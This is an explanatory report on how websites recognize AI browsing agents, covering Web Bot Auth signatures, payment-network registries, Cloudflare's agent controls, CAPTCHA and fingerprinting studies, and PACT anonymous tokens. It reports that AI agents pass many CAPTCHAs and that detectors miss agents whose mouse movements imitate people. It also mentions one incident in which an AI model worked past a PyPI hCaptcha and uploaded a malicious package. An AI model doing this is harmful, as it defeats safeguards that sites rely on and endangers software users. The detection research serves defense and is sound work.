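Agents must be registered with Visa to be admitted. Lohe and Allen call registered agents "trusted" and "approved" but don't explain what Visa requires of a developer. Those requirements matter to shops because Cloudflare planned a single setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defenses. A shop that turned it on would in effect let the payment companies decide which agents can use its site.

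Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth, with nonces and a tag that distinguishes browsing from buying. Mastercard hosts its own directory, so developers who want their agents to work with both Visa and Mastercard cards have to register twice. American Express announced that it would use the same signatures.

### One company as judge and entrance

Agent Community's August 2025 essay *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, by Balázs Nemethi, accepts signatures as the right way to identify automated traffic but objects to Cloudflare's role. Cloudflare helped write the standard, decides which agents are trustworthy and sells the tools that act on its decisions. New or unusual agents start at a disadvantage because they must apply to one company. Nemethi also complains that Cloudflare required a minimum amount of traffic and dropped agents that became inactive.

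The complaint about volume was fair, since Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, in force early in 2025, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which a hobbyist's agent would never reach. Cloudflare set this minimum because it looked for bots in a sample of its traffic and couldn't find the small ones. It can test a signature on a single request, which removes that difficulty, and its current policy no longer lists a minimum. Cloudflare also now gives operators a reason when it rejects them. Before August 2026, they had to email support even to learn whether anyone had reviewed their application.

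But Cloudflare's decisions now matter more. Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status on over 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth", and their wish for one is understandable after the dispute with Perplexity. If Cloudflare made a mistake, the same penalty would hurt an honest operator, and it would hurt a startup far more than it would hurt OpenAI. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their way of passing on trust may not work for people who would be at risk if they could be identified.

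In the arrangement's defense, websites can check signatures without Cloudflare. OpenAI publishes its keys, and Cloudflare gives away software that uses them. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows how to check a request that OpenAI's agent sent to a test page. SeatGeek's engineers also checked signatures on requests from ChatGPT. Cloudflare's customers can ask it to turn off its verification and check signatures on their own servers instead. PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026) adds that what operators declare to Cloudflare applies only on sites behind its network.

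This answers the worry about who can verify an agent, but Nemethi worries mainly about who admits it. A ticket seller with its own engineers can write its own rules. The owner of a small shop will probably keep the defaults, and an agent's developer can't avoid those defaults by persuading a few independent sites. Competition between providers limits the power of any one of them, but it also means developers have to apply separately to Cloudflare, Vercel, Visa and Mastercard. Shared registries could spare them some of that work. When Cloudflare proposed the format, it predicted that site owners would choose which agents to trust and keep those settings when they changed providers. Ten months later, operators still had to fill in Cloudflare's form to get verified status there.

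## Which AI developers sign: Google-Agent, Muse and others

Cloudflare, Visa and the other gatekeepers can check a signature only if an agent's developer adds one. OpenAI's browsing agent has signed its requests since at least May 2025. Google and Meta began later and sign only part of their agents' traffic. Several large websites have started to block agents, some on purpose and some by accident.

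### Google signs some requests

Google-Agent is the name that AI agents on Google's servers use when they open pages and carry out tasks for users. According to Google's *Changelog*, Google documented the name on March 20, 2026, and planned to introduce it over the following weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent* identifies the first product to use it as Project Mariner, an experimental browsing agent. PPC Land's *Google agent joins the crawler list* points out that Google-Agent's IP addresses are in a new file, user-triggered-agents.json, and not in Google's older lists of fetchers. A site that had loaded only the older lists would therefore mistake a genuine visit for a fake.

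On May 4 Google added instructions for checking signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes the protocol as experimental because the standard is still a draft and websites have decades of systems built around user-agent strings and IP addresses. Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and it recommends that sites also keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings.

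A signed request from Google-Agent includes this header:

`Signature-Agent: g="https://agent.bot.goog"`

Google publishes its public keys at that host. If a request has no signature, the site compares its address with Google's list.

Because of this fallback, the signatures don't yet make impersonation harder. An impostor who copies Google-Agent's user-agent string can leave out the signature, and the site will check the address as it did before May. That will change only when Google signs every request, because sites could then reject any unsigned request that uses the name. Until then, the signatures mainly help Google, whose agent can prove its identity even from an address that isn't on the list.

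The "g" is the kind of label the September draft requires, but Cloudflare's August instructions warned that verification would fail with such labels. Yet Google tells site owners that providers supporting the protocol probably verify these requests automatically. Cloudflare may make an exception for Google or recognize the unverified requests by their addresses.

For sites that can't tolerate any delay, Google also suggests sending the page at once and checking the signature afterwards. If the check fails, the site counts the failure against the caller in future requests. This is reasonable for a news article, since one stolen page does little harm, but it is a poor way to handle orders. It also works only if the site can recognize the caller next time, which is difficult if an impostor keeps changing addresses.

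### Meta starts without an announcement

Muse, Meta's personal agent, browses and shops for people from cloud servers. It did not identify itself to websites until October 2026, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). A suitable name, Meta-ExternalFetcher, already existed. Meta says its uses include helping AI navigate websites and complete tasks for users.

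Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at DataDome, wrote on LinkedIn on October 30 that Meta had been signing requests from "at least two" of its agents since around October 12. He named Muse and Meta-WebIndexer, the crawler for Meta's search index. At first the signed requests may have used the user-agent string Meta-ExternalTest, which Meta's documentation doesn't list. Segura found no official announcement and inferred from the traffic that Meta was running a test.

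He said the number of signed requests was growing but still relatively small, though he gave no count. He concluded that sites still need fingerprinting to recognize the rest. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but the conclusion follows from the small number of signed requests.

Rijo found that, as of October 31, Meta's crawler page did not mention Web Bot Auth or a key directory, and IP addresses were the only way it gave to verify a crawler. Google has published agent.bot.goog as its agent's identity, so site owners know what to look for. Without a similar statement from Meta, they have to judge whether the domain in a signed request belongs to Meta.

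Amazon blocked Muse about three weeks before the first signatures, partly because the agent didn't identify itself. The signatures are more likely to be part of a wider project than a response to the block, because Meta also began signing for Meta-WebIndexer, which already identified itself.

Because Meta signs only some of Muse's requests, a site rule that blocks Muse by its signature stops the signed requests and lets the unsigned ones through. The rule becomes useful once Meta signs every request, or if the site can recognize the unsigned ones in some other way.

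### Browser services and the remaining developers

Companies that rent out cloud browsers were among the first to sign requests, because sites often mistake their customers' agents for scrapers. Browserbase adopted Web Bot Auth in partnership with Cloudflare and wants sites to take a Browserbase identity to mean "a trustworthy human, with an agent acting on their behalf". But the signature proves only that the request came through Browserbase, so a site still depends on how carefully Browserbase chooses and supervises its customers.

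Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore also signs for all its customers with one key, but Rijo reports that Amazon plans keys for individual customers. A site could then distinguish one company's agents from another's, though not the people who use them.

| Company | What it signs | Since | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent, previously Operator | May 2025 or earlier | OpenAI, Rijo |
| Browserbase | Browsers it rents to developers | August 2025 or earlier | Browserbase, Lee |
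| Amazon | Browsers on Bedrock AgentCore | Late 2025 or earlier | Rijo |
| Google | Some Google-Agent requests | May 2026 or earlier | Google |
| Meta | Some requests from Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | About October 12, 2026 | Rijo, citing Segura; no announcement from Meta by October 31 |

For the crawlers of Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, sites can still use the published address lists.

### Sites that turn agents away

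In October 2026 The Verge reported that a growing number of websites were refusing agents, and Neely (2026) summarizes the examples in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts, citing security. Delta Air Lines stops them from booking tickets. Yelp admits only agents covered by its paid data licensing program. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and at Amtrak, the US passenger railroad. The agents affected include Meta's Muse, OpenAI's personal agent dots and xAI's Grok, according to the French article *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*.

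Amazon's block on Muse in September was also deliberate. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reported that Amazon had asked Meta to keep the agent out of its store and Meta had refused. Manic (2026) writes in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use because Muse had no user-agent name for a robots.txt rule and because the hacking law was no longer available. That law may still be available against Muse, however, because the appeals court rejected Amazon's hacking claim over Comet on the grounds that Comet's requests came from the user's own browser, whereas Muse contacts websites from Meta's cloud.

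Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer who sent it. That is true of a shopper, but a bank can reasonably put account security ahead of one visit. Neely suspects that some companies are protecting their direct relationship with customers, and sees Yelp's condition as "a price list, not a principle".

Other blocks are accidental. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare train times. The agent visits from a data center, identifies its browser as Chrome and opens twenty pages in a minute. Anti-bot software made to stop scrapers may well block it, although nobody at the railroad decided to refuse agents. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) likewise distinguishes agents that sites block manually from agents that their software mistakes for scrapers. Users see an error page either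 way, so the user reports about Cars.com and Amtrak don't show which kind of block occurred. In *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, Owen (2026) advises checking that a site allows agents before relying on one for a task there.

Signatures could prevent many of the accidental blocks if the site's software checks them and the site has chosen to admit the agent. They would also help Yelp distinguish agents that have paid from those that haven't. But a signature gives Delta no reason to accept bookings, and it makes a deliberate block easier to enforce. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Both companies already use signatures for some of their agents, so anonymity can't be Amazon's only objection.

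### Many users behind one signature

Even for a site that allows agents, a signature shared by thousands of people is a problem. Suppose a service called Errand sends its agent to a ticket seller for 10,000 customers in a month, and one customer uses it to buy hundreds of seats for resale, against the seller's rules. Every request carries Errand's signature and comes from Errand's servers, so neither identifies the customer responsible.

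If those customers had used their own browsers, the seller could have blocked just the reseller's address or cookie. Blocking Errand's signature would stop the reseller but also shut out 9,999 people who did nothing wrong.

Request limits cause the same trouble even when no one abuses the site. Suppose the seller allows each visitor 60 requests a minute. If 100 of Errand's customers are active at once and each opens two pages a minute, the seller counts 200 requests from a single visitor and slows down all 100 customers.

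Errand knows which customer is responsible, so the seller could complain to Errand and wait for it to act, but this takes time and Errand may not want to lose a paying customer. AWS's account codes avoid the wait, but only for agents on AWS's platform. Errand could also sign with a different key for each customer, but this would let sites track individual people.

### Cloudflare's controls for each agent

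Cloudflare published two posts on this subject in November 2026. *See the agents, set the terms* (2026), dated November 4, announced tools for seeing and controlling personal agents. The tools partly answer a complaint from the summer, when Cloudflare had begun letting customers switch search, agent and training traffic on or off separately. Alvey (2026) wrote in *One size doesn't fit all* that businesses need to decide about each service. One publisher might want to block only Perplexity's bots because it was negotiating a deal with Perplexity, while another already had such a deal and wanted to block OpenAI.

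With the new tools, a site owner can see which personal agents visit and how many requests each sends. The owner can allow each supported agent, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). A recipe site could allow dots everywhere but block Muse on pages with ads. The owner can also select one agent and see which pages it requested, what responses it received and which networks it came from. These controls identify the company whose agent sent the request but not the user, so the ticket seller could block Errand entirely but couldn't single out the reseller.

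Other additions do reveal something about the user. AiSeek reports that a site's records of logins and new accounts now show whether a personal agent was involved and, if so, which one. If the site uses Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, it can also link an agent's activity to individual accounts and count the accounts each agent serves.

A bank might find this useful when a customer logs in through an agent for the first time. But the site also learns that the customer uses Muse, which she may not have meant to disclose. A shop could use that to offer her better service, or to treat her as less likely to look at advertisements.

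### The Hashed User ID

The feature that addresses the reseller directly is the Hashed User ID. Cloudflare creates it by hashing the username with which someone logs in to a website, and the result differs from one domain to the next. Suppose the reseller's username is "frontrow" on both the ticket site and a news site. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Errand's agent logs in to the ticket site as "frontrow". Cloudflare combines the username with the site's domain and hashes them to get, say, 4c1e.
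2. Whenever "frontrow" logs in there, Cloudflare gets 4c1e again. The seller notices that this account keeps buying seats in bulk.
3. The seller blocks 4c1e. Errand's other customers have different IDs and can still buy tickets.
4. On the news site the same username produces a different ID, say b907, so the two sites can't connect their records by comparing IDs.

Errand doesn't have to cooperate, since the ID comes from the account on the ticket site, not from anything Errand declares. Customers could use this method and the new agent controls at the same time, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026).

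The ticket seller learns nothing new from the ID about who the customer is, because the seller already has the username. But the ID makes it easy to follow everything the account does on the site, whether the customer or an agent is clicking. Whether the ID hides the username from anyone else who sees it depends on how Cloudflare computes the hash. Many usernames are email addresses, so someone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match, unless Cloudflare mixes a secret number into the hash.

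The method is limited because it depends on accounts. The reseller can get another ID by opening another account. Visitors who read pages without logging in have no username to hash, so the ID doesn't help a publisher whose articles an agent copies. The ID also does little to identify an attacker who tries stolen passwords on a thousand accounts through the same agent. The attempts would produce a thousand IDs, one for each victim, and if the seller blocked those IDs, it would lock out the victims.

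### Trusted Agent Delegation

The second post, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), appeared on November 5 and announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation. The coalition plans to work on open standards that would let an agent prove who it is and whom it works for. Unlike the controls and the Hashed User ID, these standards are only planned. Cloudflare intends to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo notes that the company didn't name the coalition's members.

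In the post, Bryan Becker lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, such as disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an ad. He argues that websites bear nearly all the burden. He proposes that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. The ticket seller should still be able to recognize a loyal customer and hold the reseller responsible when either sends an agent. Sites should also be able to identify the agent and its operator, since an agent can do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once.

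A website that distrusts VPNs, which hide a visitor's address behind a shared one, can block them and ask people to switch them off. Becker argues that this approach will stop working for agents once they make up most traffic, which he expects may happen soon. He gives no date and no figure for agents' current share of traffic, so his argument is stronger as a warning than as a description of the web today. A small shop can still refuse every agent and lose few customers.

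Becker's rule seems fair when someone uses an agent to escape the consequences of abuse. It is harder to apply to a person who visits a news site without logging in. The site normally receives an IP address and perhaps a cookie, and people who use VPNs deliberately reveal less. If the standard requires agents to pass on what an ordinary browser would show, users lose some privacy that agents now give them by accident. If the standard lets agents withhold that information, the site still cannot tell two readers apart.

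Cloudflare proposes a four-level scale of user identity, so that a site could ask for less information from someone reading a page than from someone making a purchase. How much users reveal would depend largely on what sites are allowed to demand at each level. A shop has good reason to ask for a full identity before showing a price if it is allowed to. Other engineers propose anonymous tokens, which would let an agent show that someone vouches for its user without naming the user.

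Flanagan observes that internet standards groups have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and that AI agents expose the unsolved problems faster and at greater scale.

Cloudflare's paper is mainly about agents that run on remote servers and deals separately with those on a user's own computer, such as the open-source OpenClaw. With a local agent, as with Comet, a site can recognize the customer but may not detect that software is doing the shopping.

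## Recognizing agents without their help: CAPTCHAs and fingerprinting

Signatures help a site recognize only the agents that use them. To recognize others, such as Comet's assistant, sites use CAPTCHAs, which are tests that people should pass and programs should fail. They also use fingerprinting, which compares a visitor's connection, browser and behavior with those of known programs and people.

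### What a CAPTCHA tests

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A traditional CAPTCHA shows distorted letters to type, or a grid of photographs in which the visitor has to click on, say, every bus. Its designers assumed that this would be easy for people and hard for programs. Sites place CAPTCHAs in front of actions that programs abuse, such as opening accounts and logging in.

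Most CAPTCHAs now in use show no puzzle. In *Broken Gates* (2026), Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues crawled the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one of four common CAPTCHA products on 35,786 of them. The real number must be higher, since sites usually put CAPTCHAs on inner pages such as the login page.

| Product | What the visitor sees | What the product checks | Share of CAPTCHAs found |
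|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | Behavior and browser | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A checkbox or nothing, then an image grid in doubtful cases | Background signals, then the answer | 25% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A checkbox or nothing | Browser | 5% |
| hCaptcha | An image puzzle | The answer | 3% |

reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score between 0 and 1, and the default threshold for letting a visitor through is 0.5. So two thirds of these CAPTCHAs no longer test whether the visitor can do something that programs can't. They estimate from signals whether the visitor is a person, which is really fingerprinting. Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a broader product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, but the checks work as before.

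### How often AI agents pass

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of CAPTCHA puzzle on simulated web pages, which they had to solve by clicking, dragging and typing like any visitor. The table shows the success rates of the five best models. In the last column, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were a plausible way to reach it.

| Model | Ten ordinary types | Five harder versions | Eight types with the actions checked |
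|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok-4 | 58.2% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

The type of puzzle matters as much as the model. Four of these five models read distorted text without error, and Grok-4 was 97.8% accurate. But even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time when it had to click icons in a given order. Checking the actions made the biggest difference. On the same eight puzzle types, Opus gave the right answer 88% of the time but usually failed when its clicks and drags were also checked. The puzzles were imitations of commercial ones, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do now.

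*Robot Visions* (2026) reports that software built on free vision models, running on an ordinary user's own machine, passed 92.6% of 500 sessions on Google's live reCAPTCHA service. In 2016, researchers reached about 71% with the image recognition of the time.

A far more capable model did much worse on another type of CAPTCHA. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of a security incident at Anthropic in which a Claude model had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images so many times that the test expired. *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, identifies the model as Mythos 5 and the test as an hCaptcha on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The model was trying to open an account there, and hundreds of the transcript's 1,022 pages concern the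 CAPTCHA. The model eventually uploaded a malicious package, so the CAPTCHA apparently only delayed it.

### The layers of a fingerprint

A site, or the content delivery network in front of it, can collect a fingerprint in three layers.

A site first receives information from the network connection, including the visitor's IP address and the message a browser sends to open an encrypted connection. This message lists the encryption methods and optional features the browser supports, which vary with the software. A widely used tool called JA4 condenses the list into a short code. A simple script that sends Chrome's user-agent string will usually have a different JA4 code from Chrome's, but an agent that controls a real copy of Chrome has the same code as a person using Chrome.

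The second layer is the browser, where a script on the page reads properties such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Two research teams independently found that ChatGPT agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, a core count that few real computers have. Contradictions can also reveal an agent, such as when the user-agent string gives one browser version and the page's script finds another.

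The third layer is behavior, meaning how the visitor moves the mouse, scrolls and types. This takes longer to collect, because the visitor has to do something first.

### FP-Agent: seven agents and 56 students

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, tested the browser and behavior layers on seven agents: ChatGPT agent, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying to a forum thread. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 sessions.

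The agents behaved very differently from the students. Between clicks, the students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target. The agents scrolled in sudden jumps. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms. Manus typed key by key, but with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. ChatGPT agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac and then pasted with Ctrl+V, the Windows shortcut.

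Wang and colleagues turned each session into 418 browser features and 50 behavioral ones. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest, using it to attribute each session to a person or to one of the seven agents. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of sessions attributed to Comet, for example, that were Comet's) with recall (the share of Comet's sessions that were attributed to Comet). F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. They then repeated the test with one task left out of the training, to see how well the classifier worked on an unfamiliar site.

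| Features | All tasks in training | Flight booking left out | Shopping left out | Forum left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Behavior | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Browser features did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Behavior distinguished them almost perfectly, but much less well on a new task. A real website is always a new task, so the lower figures better indicate how well such a classifier would work for a site owner who doesn't retrain it.

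The combined scores held up well on new tasks, but they may partly reflect the design of the experiment. The agents ran on a few laboratory computers or in their operators' clouds, while the students used their own machines, so a classifier could learn to recognize the computers instead of the agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents outside the laboratory may well share browser fingerprints. They also caution that they tested only seven agents, that undergraduates don't represent everyone, and that agents may come to behave more like people. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) supports the last concern, reporting that the detector released with *FP-Agent* classified agents as human once their mouse movements imitated a person's.

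For comparison, Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognized Manus because the agent identified itself.

Agents may be hard to detect partly because most commercial detectors sort visitors into people and bots, and an agent in a real browser doesn't closely resemble either. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors on people and conventional bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of these sessions as human. When the team added "agent" as a third category, the detectors identified every agent session. They detected the software that passes Claude's commands to the browser,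 not any trace of Claude's reasoning, so an agent using a different control program might look quite different. The human data also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms and read articles, which probably made the two easier to tell apart.

### Nine protected sites and two Linux machines

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, used only what a site can collect from a single visit, leaving out behavior. They set up one unprotected website and nine others, each with a different defense or combination of defenses. In January and February 2026 they sent six agents to these sites to fill in a short form, along with simple scrapers and conventional browser automation. The table shows how the agents did in their normal modes against three of the defenses. Prosopo is an open-source CAPTCHA.

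| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Claude for Chrome | Passed | Passed with Sonnet 4.5, failed with Opus 4.5 | Passed |
| ChatGPT agent | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Browser Use | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Crawl4AI | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Skyvern | Failed | Ran out of time | Passed |

Claude for Chrome (running Sonnet 4.5) and OpenClaw got through all nine protected sites. Turnstile, Cloudflare's CAPTCHA, stopped only ChatGPT agent, which it left waiting on the verification page but never refused outright. ChatGPT agent was the only one in the group that proved its identity, using a signature on its requests that Cloudflare can verify.

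Most of the agents got past most of the defenses, but they could still be recognized by their fingerprints. Fayolle and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,370 visits to tell whether each came from a person or a tool, and which tool it was.

| Layers used | Visits attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection (JA4) | 45.4% |
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
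| All layers | 99.3% |

The network layers worked well for agents in the cloud. ChatGPT agent's JA4 code was enough to identify it every time. Agents on the user's own computer shared that computer's IP address and often its JA4 code, so only the browser layer could distinguish them. Some agents offer "stealth" modes meant to hide automation, but these often made them easier to detect because the altered properties contradicted one another.

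All the human visits came from the research team's two Linux computers, which also ran the local agents, so a classifier couldn't separate people from local agents just by recognizing the machine, as it could in *FP-Agent*. But visits from two computers are almost no evidence of how often the classifier would mistake an ordinary visitor for an agent. Fayolle and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other browsers, operating systems or hardware. Several of the tools also changed noticeably during the four-month project.

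### How many people a detector would stop

Detection rates can be misleading on their own. Choudhary and colleagues trained one detector on a single feature, the straightness of the cursor's path, and it caught 100% of the agents because it classified every visitor, including people, as an agent.

Even a good detector stops a lot of people if agents are rare. Suppose a shop gets a million visits, 1% from unsigned agents and the rest from people. A detector that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 9,900 visits from each group.

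- The shop has 10,000 visits from agents, and the detector stops 9,900 of them.
- It has 990,000 visits from people, and the detector stops 9,900 of those too.

Half of the visitors it stops are therefore customers. The next table varies the assumptions but keeps the 99% detection rate.

| Agents' share of visits | People wrongly flagged | Agents stopped | People stopped | People among all those stopped |
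|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 1% | 86,130 | 9,130 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,900 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 9,900 | 26,730 | 73% |

The 8.7% figure, which Wang and colleagues cite from Cloudflare, is the share of web page requests in 2025 that came from AI bots of all kinds. It includes crawlers that identify themselves, so the share from agents that a shop would need a detector to recognize is probably much smaller.

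The 2.7% comes from the size of the *FP-Agent* test, which used a fifth of the human sessions, or about 109. The combined classifier got all of them right, but a classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of people would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The test therefore can't rule out a rate that high, and the evidence is weaker still because each student contributed several sessions.

Some people are also much more likely to be flagged than others. Someone who navigates with the keyboard because of a disability may never move the mouse, and a password manager fills in a form without typing. Both look somewhat like the agents in *FP-Agent*, and its 56 undergraduates probably included few people who browse like this.

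A site can reduce the harm from these errors by giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. Customers flagged by mistake then lose a few seconds but can still make their purchase. However, agents can now pass many CAPTCHAs too.

### Proof-of-Agentness

Some online services are built for agents and want to keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) therefore proposes a reversed CAPTCHA that checks whether a language model is taking part in the interaction. A signature can't establish this, because an operator can also sign requests from a script that uses no AI.

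Their test works as follows.

1. The service picks a report template and fills it with random names and values. It keeps these values, so it can compute the right answer itself.
2. It sends the visitor the finished report, typically about 800 words long, with a question. In one example, the report scatters laboratory measurements over many paragraphs and the question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50 (a measure of how much of a substance it takes to block something).
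3. The visitor has to find the two values, 0.14 and 8.35, among dozens of irrelevant ones and reply "CXCR4".
4. The service compares the reply with its own answer.

Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%, with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two scripts that relied on keywords and fixed patterns answered 21% and 4% correctly. The service takes about a third of a millisecond to create a question and check the answer. A model takes a few seconds to answer and uses an average of 1,647 tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

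A script that succeeds 21% of the time has a 69% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, so a service would have to limit attempts or remove the easy questions, as Xu and Li suggest. A spammer could also pay for one model answer and use a script for everything afterwards. The test therefore makes abuse harder but can't prevent it, and malicious agents pass it as easily as helpful ones.

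Xu and Li also tried to recognize agents from their behavior on a shopping site. Four classifiers correctly labeled an average of 95.8% of visits as human, bot or agent. They made no mistakes on the human visits, but there were only 24 of these, by four participants. Xu and Li then proposed an overall score for each visitor, giving the maximum of 100 to anyone who passes the test or presents a verified signature. That seems to undermine their own argument, since the signature doesn't show that a model is involved.

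### Signatures and detection compared

| | Signatures | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that don't want to be recognized | Miss them all | Finds many, but fewer once they imitate people |
| False alarms against people | None, if the site treats unsigned visitors as before | Some, and possibly more than the agents it catches |
| Privacy | Identify the operator, and the user only if the key is personal | Collects data about every visitor's device and behavior |
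| Cost | Small, mostly for the operator | Larger, and mostly for the site |
| Intent | Unknown | Unknown |

Detection reduces everyone's privacy, because a site has to examine all its visitors to find the agents. *FP-Agent* recorded 57 different browser fingerprints from the computers of 56 students. Some students must have shared a fingerprint, since the most common one covered an eighth of the sessions, but many of the others could have been recognized on a second visit even after deleting their cookies. Anonymous tokens such as PACT are meant to let visitors show that someone vouches for them without making them recognizable in this way.

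Most of the work in detection is keeping up with changes in the agents. Choudhary and colleagues found that five behavioral features worked nearly as well as 17, which would reduce the computation a detector needs, but the site would still have to retrain it. Detection also takes time. The combined classifier in *FP-Agent* needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy. Most agents took up to three minutes to complete a task, so a shop could still intervene before checkout, but a fetcher that reads one article would leave well before the minute was up.

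A website can trace a signature to an operator who can deal with a complaint, but detection may show only that the visitor uses Browser Use, which anyone can download and run. Detection shows no more about the visitor's intentions than a signature does.

### Using both, and who gains

Wang and colleagues recommend detection as a fallback for signatures, since signing is voluntary. A site would first check for a signature. If it found one, it would apply its rules for that agent, and it would run the detector on everyone else. Honest agents that sign would avoid being mistaken for scrapers, as ChatGPT agent might have been at Turnstile. Detection would also give other operators a reason to sign, since they gain little from signing if their unsigned agents get in anyway.

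But signatures don't help the people whom the detector flags by mistake. Suppose half of the shop's 10,000 agent visits now carry signatures. The detector stops 4,950 of the 5,000 unsigned agent visits, but it still stops 9,900 people, so two thirds of those it stops are now people. As more agents sign, blocking visitors based on the detector alone becomes harder to justify, and milder responses, such as a slower connection or an extra check at payment, make more sense.

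Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and DataDome check signatures and also sell detection, so they can profit both from agents that identify themselves and from agents that don't. Their warnings about hidden agents are also advertisements, although the university studies support the basic claim that signatures aren't enough. Xu and Li point out that reliable detection needs large and varied data, which favors companies that see a lot of traffic, such as Cloudflare. In July Cloudflare introduced Precursor, which analyzes behavior throughout a visit and may do better than the free controls that missed six of seven agents. Google's position is more awkward because it sells reCAPTCHA to websites and also runs Google-Agent, one of the visitors those websites have to judge.

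## Tokens that vouch for a visitor without naming it: PACT

People who use a VPN or block trackers often look like bots to a detector, and they have no operator to sign their requests. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) would let a company that already knows such a person vouch for them to other websites. For example, a browser might get tokens from a VPN provider and present one to an online shop. The shop would learn that a company it trusts vouches for the visitor, but not who the visitor is.

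Cloudflare announced PACT on June 22, 2026, together with Shopify and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. Trouton (2025) had already emailed a group at the W3C, which standardizes browser features, to suggest discussing the proposal in December 2025.

Mozilla (2026) argues that bots do harm mainly through volume, so a site that could limit each visitor's activity wouldn't need to know who they are. But a limit works only if visitors can't easily come back as somebody new, so it has to be tied to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number.

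### Issuing and spending a token

PACT builds on Privacy Pass, a 2018 protocol designed to spare users of the anonymity network Tor some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. The IETF has since standardized its architecture in RFC 9576 and its token issuance in RFC 9578. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that the most widely used version relies on blind signatures, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. We can work through a blind signature with the small RSA key from the first section, whose public numbers are 33 and 3 and whose secret number is 7.

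1. The visitor's browser picks a random number for the token, called the nullifier, say 4.
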